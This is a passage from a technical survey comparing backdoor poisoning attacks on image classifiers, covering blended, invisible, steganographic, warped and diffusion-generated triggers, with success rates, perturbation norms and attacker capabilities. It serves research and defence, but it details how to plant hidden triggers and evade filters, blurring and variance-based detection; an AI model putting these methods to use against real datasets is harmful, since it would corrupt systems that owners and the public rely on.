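In the first row, blending at a ratio of 0.02 changes no pixel in the training images by more than about five brightness levels, yet 115 such images were enough for a success rate of 83.00% at a test ratio of 0.2. At a test ratio of 0.1, the rate was 37.26%. The noise needed a higher ratio in training. With 115 images blended at 0.2, it succeeded 53.74% of the time at a test ratio of 0.2 and 97.43% at 0.5.

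Chen and colleagues thought the higher ratio was acceptable for the noise. They judged that Hello Kitty is clearly visible as a watermark at 0.2, while noise at the same ratio is still hard to notice. The blend ratio alone is therefore a poor guide to how visible a trigger is.

In the noise rows, the test ratio can also matter a lot. With a ratio of 0.1 in both training and use, 115 images gave a success rate of only 3.38%. A network can fit its poisoned training images without learning a rule that works on new faces at the same faint strength. Chen and colleagues' strict threshold, a probability above 0.85, probably lowers the figure further, since the network may have favoured the target for some faces with too low a probability to count.

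With noise, whether a fainter training trigger helped the attacker depended on the test ratio. At a test ratio of 0.1, training at 0.1 beat training at 0.2 for all four numbers of poisoned images, but at a test ratio of 0.5, training at 0.2 was at least as good every time. The results for Hello Kitty are less regular. Training at 0.02 did better than training at 0.05 with 115 images and worse with 230. These results are compatible with Flynn and colleagues' finding that an intermediate strength works best, though two training ratios per pattern are too few to locate a peak.

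Clean accuracy varied more regularly. It was higher with the stronger training trigger in all eight comparisons, which covered two trigger patterns and four numbers of poisoned images. The gap was sometimes tiny (97.82% against 97.81%), but it reached 1.6 points with 1,154 Hello Kitty images. Flynn and colleagues derive the same effect in their model. An image with a very faint trigger is nearly an ordinary face labelled with the wrong name, and fitting many such images interferes with recognising ordinary faces. Making the trigger harder for a person to see may therefore make the poisoning easier to notice in a validation test.

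The larger attacks are also easier to notice than they sound. For a target with an average number of photographs, 1,154 poisoned ones would make up about 70% of the images labeled with that person's name, so anyone who looked through them would mostly find other people.

### Barely visible glasses

Chen and colleagues' blended accessory attack used the same purple sunglasses and black-framed reading glasses, blended at a ratio of 0.2 in training images and fully opaque in test images. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned training images gave a success rate above 90%, about the same as with pasting. The model again kept its accuracy on clean images, and other glasses did not trigger the backdoor.

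The black frames did much worse. With 57 poisoned images, a large pair succeeded only 7.25% of the time. A medium-sized pair reached 22.13% with 115. The attacker needed about ten times as many poisoned images as with the purple sunglasses, although every pattern succeeded more than 90% of the time with 577.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the area covered. Sunglasses cover the whole region around the eyes, while reading glasses cover only a thin outline, so the sunglasses change more of the face and the network can more easily associate them with the target. The blending formula supports this, because the total change to an image is the ratio multiplied by the covered area and by the average contrast between the object and what is behind it. Reducing the ratio from 1 to 0.2 removes four fifths of that change, and a large object is more likely to still work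 after that loss. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of trigger characteristics, also found that a trigger's size contributes more to success than the poisoning rate does, and that the rate hardly mattered with large triggers.

Area can't be the only factor, because black frames worked about as well as purple sunglasses when Chen and colleagues pasted them in opaquely. Area seems to matter mainly when the trigger is faint. The two pairs also differ in colour, and some people in the dataset may wear dark-framed glasses in photos labelled with their correct names. Separating these causes would require testing frames of equal area in different colours, which Chen and colleagues did not do.

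They tested whether a simple filter would catch the blended glasses. The filter averaged all the training images and removed the 5% furthest from that average, but none of the poisoned images were among them. This is unsurprising because the blend changes a small region by at most 0.2 per pixel, and ordinary photographs of faces differ from the average by much more.

Aseervatham and colleagues' defence uses a more specific clue, the unusually uniform pixel values under a trigger that always sits in the same place. Blending at ratio $\alpha$ multiplies the variance of those pixels by $(1-\alpha)^2$, so a fainter training trigger leaves less of this clue. An opaque trigger reduces the variance to zero, which is easy to spot, but the pixels keep 64% of their normal variance at a ratio of 0.2 and 96% at 0.02.

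Using a faint trigger in training and a strong one in the test also works when the poisoned images keep their correct labels. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, credit the idea to Chen and colleagues. They altered CIFAR-10 images to make them hard to classify without the trigger, a small black-and-white pattern in the corners. They added the pattern faintly, brightening the pixels under its white squares by 16 on a 0-to-255 scale and darkening those under its black squares by the same amount. They then tested both this faint trigger and the full black-and-white one. Wherever the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the full one worked essentially 100% of the time.

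### When most of the network is fixed

Chen and colleagues repeated the attacks on VGG-Face, again retraining only its last layer. With purple sunglasses blended faintly into the images, the attack needed 577 images to reach 85.44% and 1,154 to reach 95.12%, about five times as many as with the same glasses pasted opaquely.

The whole-image patterns changed places, as a comparison at equal ratios shows:

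| Pattern ($\alpha_{\text{train}}$, $\alpha_{\text{test}}$) | DeepID, all layers trained | VGG-Face, last layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty (0.05, 0.2) | 230 images: 95.70% | 1,154 images: 92.70% |
| Noise (0.2, 0.5) | 115 images: 97.43% | 11 images: 99.86% |

Eleven images are only about 2% of an average target's photographs. Chen and colleagues conclude that a pretrained network makes attacks with some patterns harder and with others easier, and the table supports this. The table doesn't show that noise is generally the better pattern for VGG-Face, because the noise was also used at higher ratios, which gave it an advantage.

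Theory gives some reason to expect noise to work well as a trigger. In Flynn and colleagues' model, a trigger of a given strength works best along the direction in which ordinary images vary least. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar principle. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a pattern that alternates between lighter and darker pixels stands out statistically even when it is faint. The paper's checkerboard pattern achieved a success rate of up to 95.72% when added to just 20 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, with no pixel changed by more than 10/255. Random noise also varies sharply from pixel to pixel, unlike a cartoon, which has large smooth areas.

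By that reasoning, noise should also have been the stronger pattern on DeepID, but there Hello Kitty worked at a tenth of the training ratio that noise needed. Image size may partly explain the difference. DeepID takes pictures of 47 by 55 pixels, while VGG-Face takes pictures of 224 by 224. If Chen and colleagues blended in the pattern before shrinking the pictures, the shrinking would have averaged away much of the noise but left the cartoon's outline intact.

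### Between the visible and the invisible

Blending connects the two families of trigger because the ratio can take any value in between. At $\alpha = 1$ the attacker replaces pixels, as with any pasted object. At the other end, the whole-image formula can be rearranged as

$$\tilde{x} = (x + \alpha v) - \alpha x.$$

The part in brackets is an additive trigger with the fixed perturbation $u = \alpha v$, and the last term slightly darkens the original photograph. When $\alpha$ is 0.02, the darkening is 2%, so blending and adding give nearly the same result. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same noise pattern at a strength of 0.2 in two triggers, one blended and one added.

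Xiang and colleagues classify pasted glasses as a perceptible trigger and Chen and colleagues' faint "watermark" as an imperceptible one. Their formula for the watermark is the same as for pasting, except that the mask contains a very small number in place of the 1s. The same pair of glasses can therefore be an imperceptible trigger in the training set and a perceptible one at test time. This makes sense if perceptibility is a property of a particular altered image, but it makes it hard to give the whole attack a single label.

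Later papers disagree about whether blended triggers are visible. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, lists "Blended" as invisible. Wang and colleagues also mark it as not visible but call it semantic, meaning the pattern depicts something recognisable. Abbasi and colleagues group blended triggers with invisible and frequency-based ones, and *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) rates their visibility as "medium". *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which uses backdoors to test methods for explaining a network's decisions, describes its blended patterns as visible.

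These labels matter because Blended has become one of the standard attacks for testing new defences. Wu and colleagues implemented it as one of 16 attacks, and their benchmark covers 11,492 combinations of attack, defence, network, dataset and poisoning rate. The blend ratio is usually 0.2. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) uses this ratio with random noise, and *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) uses it with Hello Kitty. Chen and colleagues described Hello Kitty at 0.2 as clearly visible, which is a problem for anyone who treats Blended as representative of invisible triggers.

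The ratio also makes less difference on the small datasets common in this research than it did with faces, because success is already near its ceiling at 0.1 and a more opaque test trigger can barely raise it. In the explainability benchmark, blended triggers on CIFAR-10 succeeded 99.3% of the time at a ratio of 0.1, 99.9% at 0.3 and 100% from 0.5 upwards. The figures for German traffic signs were almost the same.

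Papers that use Blended as a baseline commonly give one blend ratio for the whole attack, which omits the original version's most distinctive feature: the trigger could be fainter in training than at test time. A defence that removes a trigger blended at 0.2 in both stages has not necessarily been tested against an attacker who trains at 0.02 and then wears the physical trigger object at test time.

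## Invisible triggers and what they ask of the attacker

At a blend ratio of 0.02, mixing a pattern into a photograph is almost the same as adding small numbers to its pixels. Most work on invisible triggers starts from the addition itself, which Xiang and colleagues write as

$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{clip}(x + u), \qquad \|u\|_p < \varepsilon.$$

The perturbation $u$ is a grid of numbers the size of the image, and the attacker adds the same grid to every image. The function "clip" turns any result below 0 into 0 and any above 1 into 1, because an image file can't store values outside that range. A pixel at 0.99 that should rise by 0.03 stops at 1, so very bright and very dark areas lose part of the trigger. The condition on the right keeps the size of $u$, measured by a norm, below a limit $\varepsilon$.

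### Three ways to measure a small change

A norm turns the whole grid of changes into a single number. If $u_i$ is the change to the $i$-th value, the three norms in common use are

$$\|u\|_0 = \#\{i : u_i \neq 0\}, \qquad \|u\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i u_i^2}, \qquad \|u\|_\infty = \max_i |u_i|.$$

The $L_0$ norm counts the colour values that change in an image and ignores how much each one changes, though many papers count pixels instead. A limit on it allows drastic changes in very few places. Xiang and colleagues show an example from earlier work in which the attacker alters one pixel in a picture of an aeroplane and labels the picture "bird".

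The $L_2$ norm is based on the sum of the squared changes, so a large change increases it far more than a small one. A limit on it suits a faint pattern that covers the whole image. The $L_\infty$ norm is the size of the largest single change. With a cap of 8/255, the attacker may change every value by up to eight of the 256 brightness levels.

These norms can rank the same two triggers in opposite orders. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 values. Suppose a pair of glasses covers 5% of the pixels and changes each value there by 0.5. Its $L_2$ norm is

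$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.05 \times 150{,}528} \approx 43.4.$$

A change of 8/255 to every value in the image gives

$$\tfrac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2.$$

The table adds some other changes to the same image, worked out in the same way.

| Change | Pixels changed | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, each value changed by 0.5 | 2,509 | 43.4 | 0.5 |
| The same glasses blended in at 0.2 | 2,509 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
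| Every value changed by 8/255 | 50,176 | 12.2 | 0.03 |
| Random noise blended in at 0.2 | nearly all | 22 to 45 | up to 0.2 |
| A black square of 7 by 7 pixels on a white wall | 49 | 12.1 | 1 |
| One pixel turned from black to white | 1 | 1.7 | 1 |

The opaque glasses are about three and a half times as large as the faint change to every value by the $L_2$ norm and sixteen times as large by the $L_\infty$ norm, but only a twentieth as large by the $L_0$ norm. The black square has almost the same $L_2$ norm as the change of 8/255, but most people would spot the square at once.

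A norm is only a proxy for what a person would see, and the noise is the hardest case for judging visibility this way. At a blend ratio of 0.2, it can change a value by up to 51 brightness levels, six times the cap of 8, and on a photograph with many very dark or very bright areas its $L_2$ norm matches that of the glasses. Chen and colleagues still found the noise hard to notice, though they could clearly see Hello Kitty, which has the same limit per pixel. Their finding about the noise rests on their own judgement of their own pictures, and Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, report that trained viewers rarely missed blended triggers.

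Some papers use measures that sound closer to human vision. *IU* (2026), which presents an additive trigger, limits visibility with a threshold on the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. For pixel values between 0 and 1 and an image with $N$ values, this is

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{N}{\|u\|_2^2},$$

in decibels, and a higher figure means a smaller change. The change of 8/255 everywhere comes to 30.1 decibels and the glasses to 19.0. A PSNR threshold is thus an $L_2$ limit in different units, with the same weaknesses. The paper also includes enlarged versions of its example pictures, because in small ones a reader might miss a trigger merely on account of the printed size.

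*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) uses two measures of similarity that depend less directly on pixel differences. One compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the original and altered images block by block. The other, LPIPS, passes both images through a network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's internal features, with weights chosen to match people's judgements of similarity. These measures are probably better proxies for what people notice, but they don't replace asking people.

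### Fixed patterns and computed ones

An attacker who has settled on a limit still has to choose $u$. *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (Liao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of doing so. In the first, called static, the attacker divides the image into small squares and brightens the pixel at the same position in every square by the same amount. If the squares are two pixels by two, this produces a regular grid of faint dots on a quarter of the pixels, which the attacker can draw without a network or any data.

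Their second kind, the adaptive perturbation, comes out of a calculation on a trained network. The attacker goes through images $x_i$ of the source class one at a time. If the network doesn't yet classify $x_i + u$ as the target class $t$, the attacker looks for the smallest extra change that would achieve this:

$$\Delta u_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f_\theta(x_i + u + r) = t,$$

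where $f_\theta$ stands for the predicted class. The attacker adds $\Delta u_i$ to $u$, trims the result to keep it under the $L_\infty$ cap, and moves on to the next image. The method extends earlier work on adversarial examples, and the search is much the same. But the finished $u$ doesn't have to fool the network by itself. It only needs to push images some way towards the target class, and training on the poisoned images does the rest.

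Liao and colleagues tested both kinds on German traffic signs in 43 classes, with no pixel value changed by more than 10 levels. They used five pairs of source and target classes, such as "no entry" and "ahead only". The attacker didn't know the victim's network and computed the adaptive perturbation on a substitute network with a different design. In some runs the attacker could use the victim's training images, and in others only a separate collection. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

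| Perturbation | Attacker's images | 4,000 poisoned | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | victim's own | 94.8 | 96.6 | 97.2 | 97.6 |
| Adaptive | separate | 88.1 | 90.6 | 89.1 | 91.6 |
| Static | victim's own | 72.1 | 62.9 | 93.2 | 88.2 |
| Static | separate | 22.0 | 48.0 | 54.5 | 50.9 |

Clean accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. The adaptive perturbation outperformed the static one in every comparison, and the static one gave erratic results. The static perturbation did worst with separate images. Liao and colleagues attributed this to a lack of variety, which led the network to memorise the poisoned pictures instead of learning the pattern. That explanation is plausible, because the separate collection held only about 550 images per class on average, so thousands of poisoned images from a single class must have included many repeats.

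Liao and colleagues describe their attack as needing few poisoned images, with poisoning rates here between 1.7 and 4.7%. As with the faces, the share of the target class is much higher. Their training sets averaged around 5,000 images per class, so poisoned images would make up between 40 and 70% of a typical target class. The bug that Xiang and colleagues pasted onto cats needed about 3%. The datasets and networks differ too much for a fair comparison, but the figures don't suggest that an attacker can use a fainter trigger without poisoning a larger share of the class.

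How hard an invisible trigger is to plant depends on the images. On handwritten digits, which have plain backgrounds, Liao and colleagues got nearly 100% success with ten poisoned images and a static pattern that changed pixels by a single brightness level. Street photographs of traffic signs contain far more variation, which can obscure such a faint pattern.

They also poisoned networks that were already deployed and still learning from new data. With four to ten poisoned images in every batch of 128, the adaptive perturbation succeeded 85 to 96% of the time. The backdoor gradually fades if the poisoning stops, so the attacker has to keep supplying poisoned images until they use the backdoor.

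Liao and colleagues blurred the test images as a defence. The success of an adaptive perturbation capped at 6 levels dropped by 34.6%, while that of a static one capped at 10 levels hardly changed. They chose different caps so that the two triggers had similar success before blurring. The adaptive pattern seems to rely on fine structure that blurring destroys. The researchers point out that an attacker can get around this defence by using blurred images as poison, but must know about the blurring in advance.

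### Hidden text and bent images

Li and colleagues borrow from steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking file. An image file stores each pixel value as eight binary digits, and changing the last digit changes the brightness by one level. For example, changing the last digit of 10001010 (138) gives 10001011 (139). Li and colleagues write a text, such as the word "Apple" repeated many times, into these last digits, using eight digits per character.

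A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the last binary digits of those values can hold a text of 384 characters. A longer text continues into the second-last digits, which changes no value by more than three levels. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the network needed 300 passes through the data to learn a 200-character text, but only 11 to learn a 600-character one. The attacker can therefore make the trigger much faster to learn by making it slightly less invisible.

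This trigger replaces part of the image rather than adding to it. The last digits of the pixel values end up the same in every poisoned picture, whatever they were before, just as the pixels under a pasted bug do. These digits are also the first thing to change when somebody resizes a picture or saves it as a JPEG.

Li and colleagues' other method starts with random noise and a trained network. They pick a neuron in the second-to-last layer with a large weight towards the target class, and adjust the noise until it strongly excites that neuron. A penalty on the $L_2$, $L_0$ or $L_\infty$ norm keeps the noise small. In the $L_0$ version, they repeatedly freeze the pixel that matters least until only a few pixels remain for the trigger. The network then learns the backdoor in two or three passes, since it already responds to the pattern.

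Nguyen and Tran add nothing to the image at all. Their WaNet attack bends it slightly, as if someone had printed the photograph on a sheet of rubber. If $p$ is a position in the picture and $F(p)$ a small shift, the altered image is

$$\tilde{x}(p) = x(p + F(p)).$$

Each pixel takes its value from a nearby point. If that point falls between pixels, the value is a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels. To make $F$, Nguyen and Tran place a four by four grid of points over the image, give each point a random shift, scale the shifts to a chosen strength and interpolate smoothly between the points. They use the same $F$ for every image. The attack succeeded on 99.55% of CIFAR-10 test images, and accuracy on clean images was 94.15%.

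Nguyen and Tran's first networks had high success rates, but they had learned small traces that the warping left in individual pixels rather than the warp itself, and a standard detector could find the backdoor. So Nguyen and Tran added a third kind of training image, warped by a randomly altered version of $F$ and labelled correctly. The traces no longer predicted the target class, and the network had to learn the specific warp $F$. This scheme alters about 30% of the training images, 10% with the trigger and 20% with randomly altered warps.

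Warping shows the limits of norms more clearly than noise does. In a picture where a straight vertical edge separates a black wall from a white sky, moving the edge sideways by one pixel turns 224 pixels from black to white. Hardly anyone would notice this change, yet its $L_2$ norm is 26, twice that of changing every value by 8/255. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) makes the general point that blending with a small ratio is a small perturbation in an obvious sense, but there isn't always a distance measure under which a warp is small.

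### Triggers from 2026

Several recent methods optimise the trigger, as Liao and colleagues did, but with better tools. The trigger in *IU* is again a grid that the attacker adds to the image, but the attacker trains a separate one for each target class. A single network can therefore hold many backdoors, and anyone who has the triggers can choose the wrong answer at the time of use. Training uses two competing losses, one for the attack's success and one for its stealth, and the attacker sets the balance between them.

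*Checkerboard*, by contrast, computes its trigger directly from a formula, so the attacker needs neither data nor a network to optimise against. In this respect the trigger resembles Liao and colleagues' earlier static dots, but a theory guides the choice of pattern.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) targets developers who have too few photographs and use an image generator to make more. The attacker poisons only generated images and keeps their correct labels. Older clean-label triggers, which act on pixels, did badly in this setting. The average success rate of one of them, COMBAT, fell from 22.7% with real photographs to 7.9% with generated ones.

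Xiang, Zhao and colleagues attributed this to how recognisable the pictures remain. A clean-label attack works best when the altered image is hard to classify by its ordinary features, because the network then has to rely on the trigger. They gave altered pictures to a network without a backdoor and measured its confidence in the correct class. For one set of ImageNet photographs, that confidence was 0.33 with real pictures and 0.45 with generated ones.

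Their remedy is to put the trigger in before the generator has finished. The generator is Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. Partway through the removal of noise, the attacker replaces the compressed picture $z$ with

$$z' = (1 + w) \odot z + b,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are grids of numbers that stay the same for every image. The attacker finds them in advance by adjusting them until a substitute classifier assigns the resulting pictures to the target class. A cap limits the change to each entry of $z$, and the remaining steps turn the altered $z$ into an ordinary-looking picture. With this method, the average confidence in the correct class fell to 0.38.

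The attack succeeded 71.7% of the time on average across six small datasets, ranging from 98.3% on a subset of CIFAR-10 to 39.9% on photographs of 196 car models. About a fifth of the target class's training images were poisoned. In a test, 20 people picked out the altered picture about as often as they would have by guessing. The attack caps changes to the compressed picture, so it achieved this result without directly limiting any norm of the pixel changes.

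### Two kinds of attacker

A visible object and an invisible perturbation can both produce success rates above 90%, so the choice between them depends largely on what the attacker can do.

| | Visible object | Invisible change |
|---|---|---|
| Access to training data | Must add images, need not see the rest | Must add images; seeing the rest helps, and some methods assume control of training |
| Knowledge of the model | None | None for fixed patterns, a similar network for computed ones |
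| Editing the image file at test time | Not needed if the object can be in the scene | Usually needed |
| Choice of source classes | Classes that the object suits | Any |
| Who else could set off the backdoor | Anyone with the object, perhaps by accident | In practice, someone who has the pattern |
| What the attacker hides | The meaning of the change | Its existence |

Attackers using visible or invisible triggers have to get pictures into the training set, but they don't strictly need to see the rest of it. Chen and colleagues' attacker had no access to the victim's data and succeeded with glasses, Hello Kitty and noise as triggers. Invisible triggers seem to lose more effectiveness without that access, judging by Liao and colleagues' results with static dots. The more elaborate methods also assume that the attacker has more control over training. Li and colleagues describe a dishonest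 cloud provider who retrains a network for a customer, and Nguyen and Tran give their attacker total control of training.

An attacker who controls the whole training process has no reason to hide the trigger in the poisoned training images, because nobody else looks at them. Guo and colleagues note that the customer in this situation can act only once the network is finished. WaNet's subtle trigger can then help only later, if somebody looks at the images given to the finished classifier. An attacker who only contributes images to someone else's dataset has more need for an inconspicuous trigger during training.

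That attacker also can't stop whoever assembles the dataset from shrinking and recompressing the pictures. A pair of glasses will still be there afterwards, but *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* warns that compression strips out fine detail and can severely weaken invisible triggers, especially the tiny perturbations common in clean-label attacks. Invisible triggers can survive some other routine operations, though. Nguyen and Tran randomly cropped and rotated their training images, and the warp still worked.

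How much an attacker needs to know about the model depends more on whether the trigger is fixed or computed than on whether it is visible. An attacker can choose sunglasses, a grid of dots or a hidden text without knowing anything about the network. The attacker needs some network to compute a perturbation, but a substitute is often enough. Liao and colleagues still got 88 to 92% with an adaptive perturbation and no knowledge of the network or its data.

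Xiang, Zhao and colleagues normally gave their substitute network the same design as the victim's. When they tried the trigger on three other designs, its success rate on the CIFAR-10 subset fell from 98% to between 74 and 85%. On the ImageNet photographs, the trigger worked about as well or better on two of the designs, but its success rate fell to 50% on the third. A poor guess about the victim's design can therefore weaken the attack considerably, though it doesn't usually ruin it.

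The two attackers differ most in the third row. Someone who wants to fool a camera above a door can put on glasses, but can't add 8/255 to chosen pixels of the camera's output without breaking into the system that carries it. Liao and colleagues illustrate their attack with a "no entry" sign that a car takes for "ahead only". The perturbation is in the image, so besides access to the training data, their attacker would need either access to the car's software or a way to make the camera capture the pattern.

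For other targets, the requirement adds no difficulty. Liao and colleagues also mention a social network that filters out harmful pictures, where users can edit their files as they like before uploading them. An invisible trigger is the more natural choice here, provided it survives any compression the service applies before filtering. Some cases fall in between. Nguyen and Tran displayed warped pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone, and the backdoor still worked.

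An attacker can choose any source classes because a faint pattern is equally hard to see in every picture. Nguyen and Tran could therefore poison every class at once, and could also use the same warp to make the classifier label each image as the next class in the list. The latter attack succeeded on 93.4% of CIFAR-10 images. Adaptive perturbations are a partial exception, because Liao and colleagues compute each one for a particular pair of classes.

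An attacker can choose the source classes but can't completely control which classes the trigger affects. Xiang and colleagues describe how, after an attack with a single source class, the trigger may also send images from other classes to the target, which earlier work called "collateral damage." This can happen with both visible and invisible triggers. It extends the attack to more images but also gives a defender more errors to find.

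An attacker also has to consider who else might use the backdoor. Chen and colleagues list secrecy of the key among their goals, so that nobody else can exploit it. A visible trigger is hard to protect in this way, because anyone who learns that a certain pair of sunglasses activates the backdoor can buy the same pair, and an innocent employee may already own one. Chen and colleagues found that other glasses never worked, which makes accidental activation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The risk is greater if the trigger is a whole category of object, such as red flowers.

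People are unlikely to produce a particular warp or grid of dots by chance. On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and Tran's network correctly classified 93.6% of images warped with a randomly altered field, almost the same accuracy as on clean images. But anyone who has both an original picture and its altered copy can subtract one from the other to recover an additive pattern $u$, except where clipping has cut it off. They can then add it to other pictures as easily as the attacker can.

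Chen and colleagues used an even narrower trigger, a single photograph of a face. They made five copies with random changes of at most five brightness levels, labelled them as another person and added them to the training set. In all ten repetitions, the network then classified the photograph and 20 new variations of it as that person. There is no visible or invisible pattern to discover, and photographs of other people don't activate the backdoor. But it works only for pictures very close to the original, so the attacker can't use it as widely as one triggered by a pair of glasses.

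### Hiding the meaning or the change

The last row of the table is the hardest to settle because the two kinds of concealment fail in different ways. An inspector who looks at a face with sunglasses sees the entire trigger but doesn't know that the sunglasses matter. With an invisible trigger, the inspector doesn't see that anything has changed.

If an inspector does find the change, a visible trigger is easier to explain innocently. People wear sunglasses, and a wrong name on a photograph may be a typing mistake. There is no comparable explanation for a hundred photographs with the same text in the last binary digits of their pixel values. An invisible trigger is therefore harder for a person glancing at the pictures to notice, but possibly easier for a program that searches for repeated numbers to detect. Such a program may also detect a pasted object if the attacker always puts it in the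 same corner.

Neither a visible nor an invisible trigger hides a false label. If a stop sign is labelled "speed limit", an inspector who reads the label can see that it is wrong, even if the trigger is invisible. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer clean-label attacks, which keep the correct labels. A correct label adds more protection when wrong labels are easy to spot, as with cats and dogs, than when few people could check them, as with the names of 1,283 strangers.

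Clean labels are harder to combine with a strong effect. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues ran six earlier methods on their small datasets of real photographs, and the best averaged 25.3%. They had tuned all of the methods to stay invisible, which may have weakened some of them. On these datasets, an attacker who hid the change and kept the label true gave up much of the attack's effect, at least until the trigger moved into the generator.

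### Attacks outside research

The attackers in this comparison are hypothetical and exist only in threat models. Researchers ran all the experiments described here, on networks they had trained or downloaded. Chen and colleagues explain the word "backdoor" with a real example, KeyBoy, which came to light in 2013. KeyBoy is conventional malware that steals information from computers and doesn't involve poisoned training images.

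The experiments show that such attacks are feasible, but not how often anyone has tried one. Public reports would be a poor guide to that, because the owner of a backdoored classifier would notice little to report. Liao and colleagues point out that a careful attacker may use the backdoor only rarely, so that the resulting errors are hidden among many ordinary ones. To find them, the owner would have to check the classifier's answers by hand, which the classifier was meant to make unnecessary.

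Intent would be even harder to prove with a visible trigger. Dozens of mislabelled photos of people in sunglasses might only reflect careless labelling, whereas the same perturbation in dozens of files would be good evidence of an attack.

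## What the network learns from a visible trigger

Suppose a training set contains 150 images of deer with the same butterfly pasted onto them, all labelled "horse". Several rules would fit these images. The network could learn to predict "horse" whenever any butterfly appears, only for that butterfly, only when it is in a certain place, or only when there is also a deer. Which rule it learns depends on the rest of the training set and on which features are easiest to learn.

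Xiang and colleagues argue that a network learns a visible trigger much as it learns any other pattern, by extracting a few key features. If so, the trigger should work anywhere in the picture, provided its position varied in training, and a damaged or incomplete copy should often work too.

### Position

The main butterfly attack varied the butterfly's position in the training images, and the trigger then worked almost anywhere in an image. To find out whether this variation mattered, Xiang and colleagues trained another network of the same kind with the butterfly in the bottom-left corner of every poisoned image. They tested it on four sets of 1,000 deer images.

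| Position in training | Position in the test | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | Random | 98.0 |
| Bottom-left corner | Same corner | 99.7 |
| Bottom-left corner | One row up | 47.8 |
| Bottom-left corner | One column to the right | 14.4 |
| Bottom-left corner | Random | 4.1 |

Some of the 4.1% may be deer that the network would have mistaken for horses anyway. Clean accuracy was 87.2%, about the same as for the other networks, so an ordinary test would not show which rule the network had learned.

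The training loss explains why variation helps. If the butterfly's position varies between images, a rule tied to one place fits only the few images that have the butterfly there, while a rule that responds to it anywhere fits all 150. If the position never changes, both rules fit every poisoned image and no clean image contradicts either, so the training loss does not favor the general rule.

Shifting the butterfly by one pixel makes a surprisingly large difference, given that a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position. The image border may explain this. These networks usually surround the image with zeros, so a filter near the edge can respond to the butterfly and the border together, and a one-pixel shift breaks that combination on one side. Nobody tested this explanation on the butterfly.

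The result is probably also an extreme case. Xiang and colleagues randomly cropped or shifted the training images in three of the other datasets, but not in this one. Many developers routinely crop or shift their training images, which would vary the trigger's position even if the attacker always put it in the same place.

Later work also finds that sensitivity to position depends on the data. *Low-ASR Backdoors* moved a trigger around the image and found that it worked only close to its original place on handwritten digits but over a wider area on CIFAR-10. *SFIBA* (2025) argues theoretically, from the similarity between test and training images, that a trigger tied to one location stops working elsewhere. *ConSeg* (2025), which attacks networks that label every pixel of a scene, goes further and says most triggers for image classifiers work only in the exact training position. That is too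 strong for triggers whose position varied in training. *ConSeg*'s own trigger still worked after it was moved, though only two test images were suitable at the largest distance, 230 pixels.

Varying a trigger's position may make it less effective. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared a black square in a fixed place with the same square at random places, using three network designs and two datasets. The random square had a lower success rate in all six combinations, by between 7 and 24 percentage points. The butterfly's success rate fell by less than two points. Perhaps a plain black square is harder to distinguish from the rest of a picture when its position varies.

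*DETOUR* varies the position of its trigger, a mug, because the tradeoff is worthwhile for an attacker who wants to use a real object.

Detectors seem to learn to recognize a trigger with less help from context than an ordinary object. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) reports that detectors rely heavily on context and may miss a familiar object against an unusual background, but that their confidence in trigger objects stayed high across ten varied backgrounds. The paper attributes this to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on one simple cue that predicts the label. The trigger is the only thing in the training data that reliably appears with the attacker's label, whereas cows, for example, usually appear with grass.

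### Noisy and incomplete triggers

To test the second prediction, Xiang and colleagues damaged the triggers in the test images without changing the trained networks. In one set of tests, they added random noise with a variance $\sigma^2$ of 0.01, 0.25 or 1 to every pixel of the object and clipped the resulting values to the range from 0 to 1. In the other set, they kept only the central part of the object, at 64% or 36% of its original size. The table shows success rates in per cent for six of the nine attacks.

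| Object | Unaltered | Noise, $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ | $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ | $\sigma^2 = 1$ | Cropped to 64% | Cropped to 36% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | 99.3 | 85.2 | 53.6 | 53.7 | 84.6 | 73.2 |
| Butterfly | 98.0 | 97.8 | 86.7 | 87.6 | 67.8 | 26.3 |
| Rainbow | 96.4 | 62.4 | 46.9 | 23.6 | 96.0 | 29.1 |
| Marmot | 92.0 | 97.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 69.0 |
| Bullet holes | 91.4 | 91.3 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 41.7 | 20.7 |
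| Sunglasses | 93.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 80.0 | 40.0 | 26.7 |

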